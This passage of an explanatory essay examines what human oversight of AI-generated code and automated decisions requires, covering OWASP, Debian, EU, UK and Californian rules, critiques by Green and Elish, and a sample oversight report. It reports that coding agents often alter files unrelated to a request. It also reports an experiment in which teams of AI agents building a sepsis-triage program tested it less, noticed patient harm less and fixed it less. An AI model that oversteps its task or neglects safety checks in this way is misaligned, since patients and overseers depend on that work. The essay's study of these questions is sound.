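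OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, takes the opposite position. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* requires a developer to review, understand and approve every AI-generated change before it is merged. An AI reviewer's approval does not meet this requirement. The team should record who approved the change and which tool and model version produced it. Reviewers should go through every file, because agents often alter files unrelated to the request. OWASP considers that tests provide "no independent assurance" when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests.

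This is guidance, so it binds only organisations that adopt it. Defra, Britain's environment department, has a similar policy for its own developers. The policy treats human review of AI-generated code as essential and requires a second reviewer for security-critical parts.

Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, often appears on the same side of the debate as OWASP but asks for less. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records an August vote on eight proposals. A ban on AI-assisted contributions needed a three-to-one majority over "none of the above" and lost to it by 257 to 144. The winning proposal beat "none of the above" by 281 to 126.

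Under the winning text, contributors should understand, review and test AI output before submitting it, and they remain responsible for it. The text doesn't require a second person to review the output or contributors to disclose that they used AI. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* observes that the project added no new check and relied on existing review, which tends to shrink as volume grows.

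"Human review" means at least two things in this dispute. For OWASP and Debian, the person who set an agent to work can satisfy the rule by reading its output. Defra adds a second reviewer who didn't write the prompt and may notice that the request itself was misread.

### What the law asks of the person

Most legal duties of human oversight concern decisions about people, such as those on loans, jobs and benefits. They usually don't cover an ordinary change to a dashboard, but they may cover a program that ranks job applicants.

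| Rule | What it covers | What it asks of the person |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, based solely on automated processing | Be available to intervene when the affected person asks, in most cases where the law permits such decisions |
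| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Take a meaningful part in the decision, or else be available to intervene afterwards |
| California's privacy regulations | Significant decisions about consumers | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |

#### The EU AI Act

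Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies mainly to the companies that build high-risk systems. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks and autonomy. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some policing and border uses are exempt from this rule.

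These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 is mostly about what a person is able to do. A company could satisfy much of it with a good interface, a well-trained operator and a stop button, and still not know how many errors the operator catches.

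#### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based "solely" on automated processing. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

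In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a person's approval to count as oversight. A bank in Germany had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

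The judgment matters for any workflow in which an automated check scores an item before a person reviews it. If the outcome nearly always follows the score, the software may legally count as making the decision, despite the human review.

#### Britain and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law, with effect from February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't list what a reviewer must do, but ministers can add detail through regulations. It also permits more automated decisions than before, as long as people can learn about the decision, contest it and have a person intervene.

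California's definition is more concrete. The state's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that apply to significant decisions from January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

A simple calculation can show when a workflow is likely to fail that test. A reviewer who decides 200 applications in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If the relevant parts of a file take ten minutes to read, the reviewer can't be analysing them, whatever their formal authority.

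### Can a duty of oversight do harm?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that such policies can make matters worse.

Green first argues that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the software's output. People also tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice. Green then argues that officials and the public nevertheless feel safer when a person makes the final decision, so a government can adopt a flawed system that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

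Green illustrates this with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score as long as they used their own discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may never do so.

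Some guidance tries to distinguish real review from rubber-stamping by how often the reviewer disagrees with the automated check, and warns that too much agreement makes a decision solely automated. Green objects that encouraging reviewers to override the check doesn't make their overrides good. Even a good reviewer will rarely disagree with a check that is accurate.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting it for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show evidence that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, he would leave the decision entirely to people.

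#### Replies to Green

The evidence on human performance is more mixed than Green's first step suggests. He cites De-Arteaga's study of the child-welfare hotline, where staff overrode many of the software's errors, and accepts that asking people for a preliminary decision can help. He says how much improvement is possible is an open empirical question.

Much of Green's evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the reviewer may have no better information than the algorithm. A reviewer who tries out a date picker, or a caseworker who phones a claimant, has evidence that the automated check didn't use, so Green's pessimism applies less in those cases.

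An approval before adoption can also become a formality, and it doesn't help a person whose case goes wrong a year later, so somebody still has to be able to correct individual decisions. Green accepts that governments shouldn't simply remove the reviewer, and he wants agencies to keep monitoring after adoption.

His central demand still holds despite these replies. If Michigan had needed to show in advance that its staff could catch MiDAS's errors, a small trial would probably have stopped the system. He is also right that reviewing individual items can't settle whether a system should exist. A perfectly accurate reviewer of face matches would still be helping to run a surveillance programme that many people think is wrong.

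### When the nearest person takes the blame

Green also worries that a duty of oversight moves responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the employees who operate it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

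One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the chain of events.

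OWASP holds that the developer who approves AI-generated code is accountable for it, and that a team shouldn't attribute a security failure to the tool. If the developer had a full queue and a manager who wanted approvals by the evening, then under this rule, the blame would fall on the person with the least control over the workload and the deadline.

One good reply to Elish is that operators sometimes do make serious mistakes, as she acknowledges about Three Mile Island. Her article opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. American safety investigators later found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. The investigators thus divided responsibility, as Elish would want, but prosecutors found no basis for charging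 the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The other reply is that people may take less care if nobody is held responsible. The sensible remedy is to match responsibility to control. A Debian contributor decides what to submit and when, so it is fair to hold them responsible for the result. An employee who can't refuse a change or take longer over it should share responsibility with whoever set those limits.

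### AI teams in which nobody owned safety

An experiment shows what can happen when responsibility is spread too thinly, although it tested AI agents, not people. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine running on the same model to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide how far to sacrifice each goal. In the teams, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder.

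The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two other models. A model that read the transcripts found that, with Mythos Preview, the teams tested the complete program less often, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. Once the researchers accounted for these behaviours across all the models, the average gap shrank from 24 points to about 4 and was no longer statistically significant.

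Adding review did not reliably help. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everything. In each setup, coders needed approval to finish a task. The gap remained even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system, or when they told every coder to take personal responsibility for safety.

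The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. With every model, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues don't show that adding reviewers causes agents to check less, because the teams also had their tasks divided among them, unlike a single agent. In a second experiment, on recommending news articles, the same behaviours appeared but explained much less of the gap. All the models came from one company.

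The underlying idea, diffusion of responsibility, comes from research on people. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Darley and Latané, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The experiment involved strangers in an emergency, so it doesn't show how colleagues behave when three of them must approve a pull request. Still, a team that requires several approvals could easily make one approver responsible for the whole change and let that person block it.

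### What an honest claim of oversight states

The claim that "a human is in the loop" leaves out nearly everything these disputes are about. A more useful claim includes the share of items a person saw, the information, time and authority the reviewer had, who may change the checks, and what the team knows about the problems it missed. The table gives an invented example for the team behind the chat dashboard.

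| What the claim states | Example for one quarter |
|---|---|
| Share of items seen | A person read 260 of 2,000 changes (13%), namely all 60 in high-cost areas and a random 200 of the rest |
| Information | The original request, the code and a running copy of the dashboard, with AI comments hidden until the reviewer had noted a first view |
| Time | An average of 14 minutes per change, with no daily quota |
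| Authority | Reviewers can block any change without asking a manager, and they blocked 11 |
| Who may change the checks | Agents can propose changes, but one of two named engineers must approve any that make a check more lenient |
| Measured misses | Two of the 200 random changes were faulty, and reviewers found 21 of 30 planted faults |

An outsider can use the last row to estimate how many faults got through. Reviewers found two faults in 200 changes, which suggests about 17 in the 1,740 that nobody read. If reviewers miss 30% of real faults, as they did with the planted ones, the estimate rises to about 25. These figures are rough because they are based on only two faults, and the 17 could easily be 2 or 60.

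This team can fairly claim that people oversee its high-stakes areas and monitor the rest by sampling, but not that people review its code. The team should also name who is responsible for the whole arrangement, including the decision to leave 87% of the changes unread. Otherwise a reviewer may be blamed for a faulty change they never saw.

If the team used the same reviewing hours to have a person approve all 2,000 changes, each change would get less than two minutes. The team could advertise that a human approves everything, but its reviewers would be much less likely to find a mistake in the billing or erasure code.
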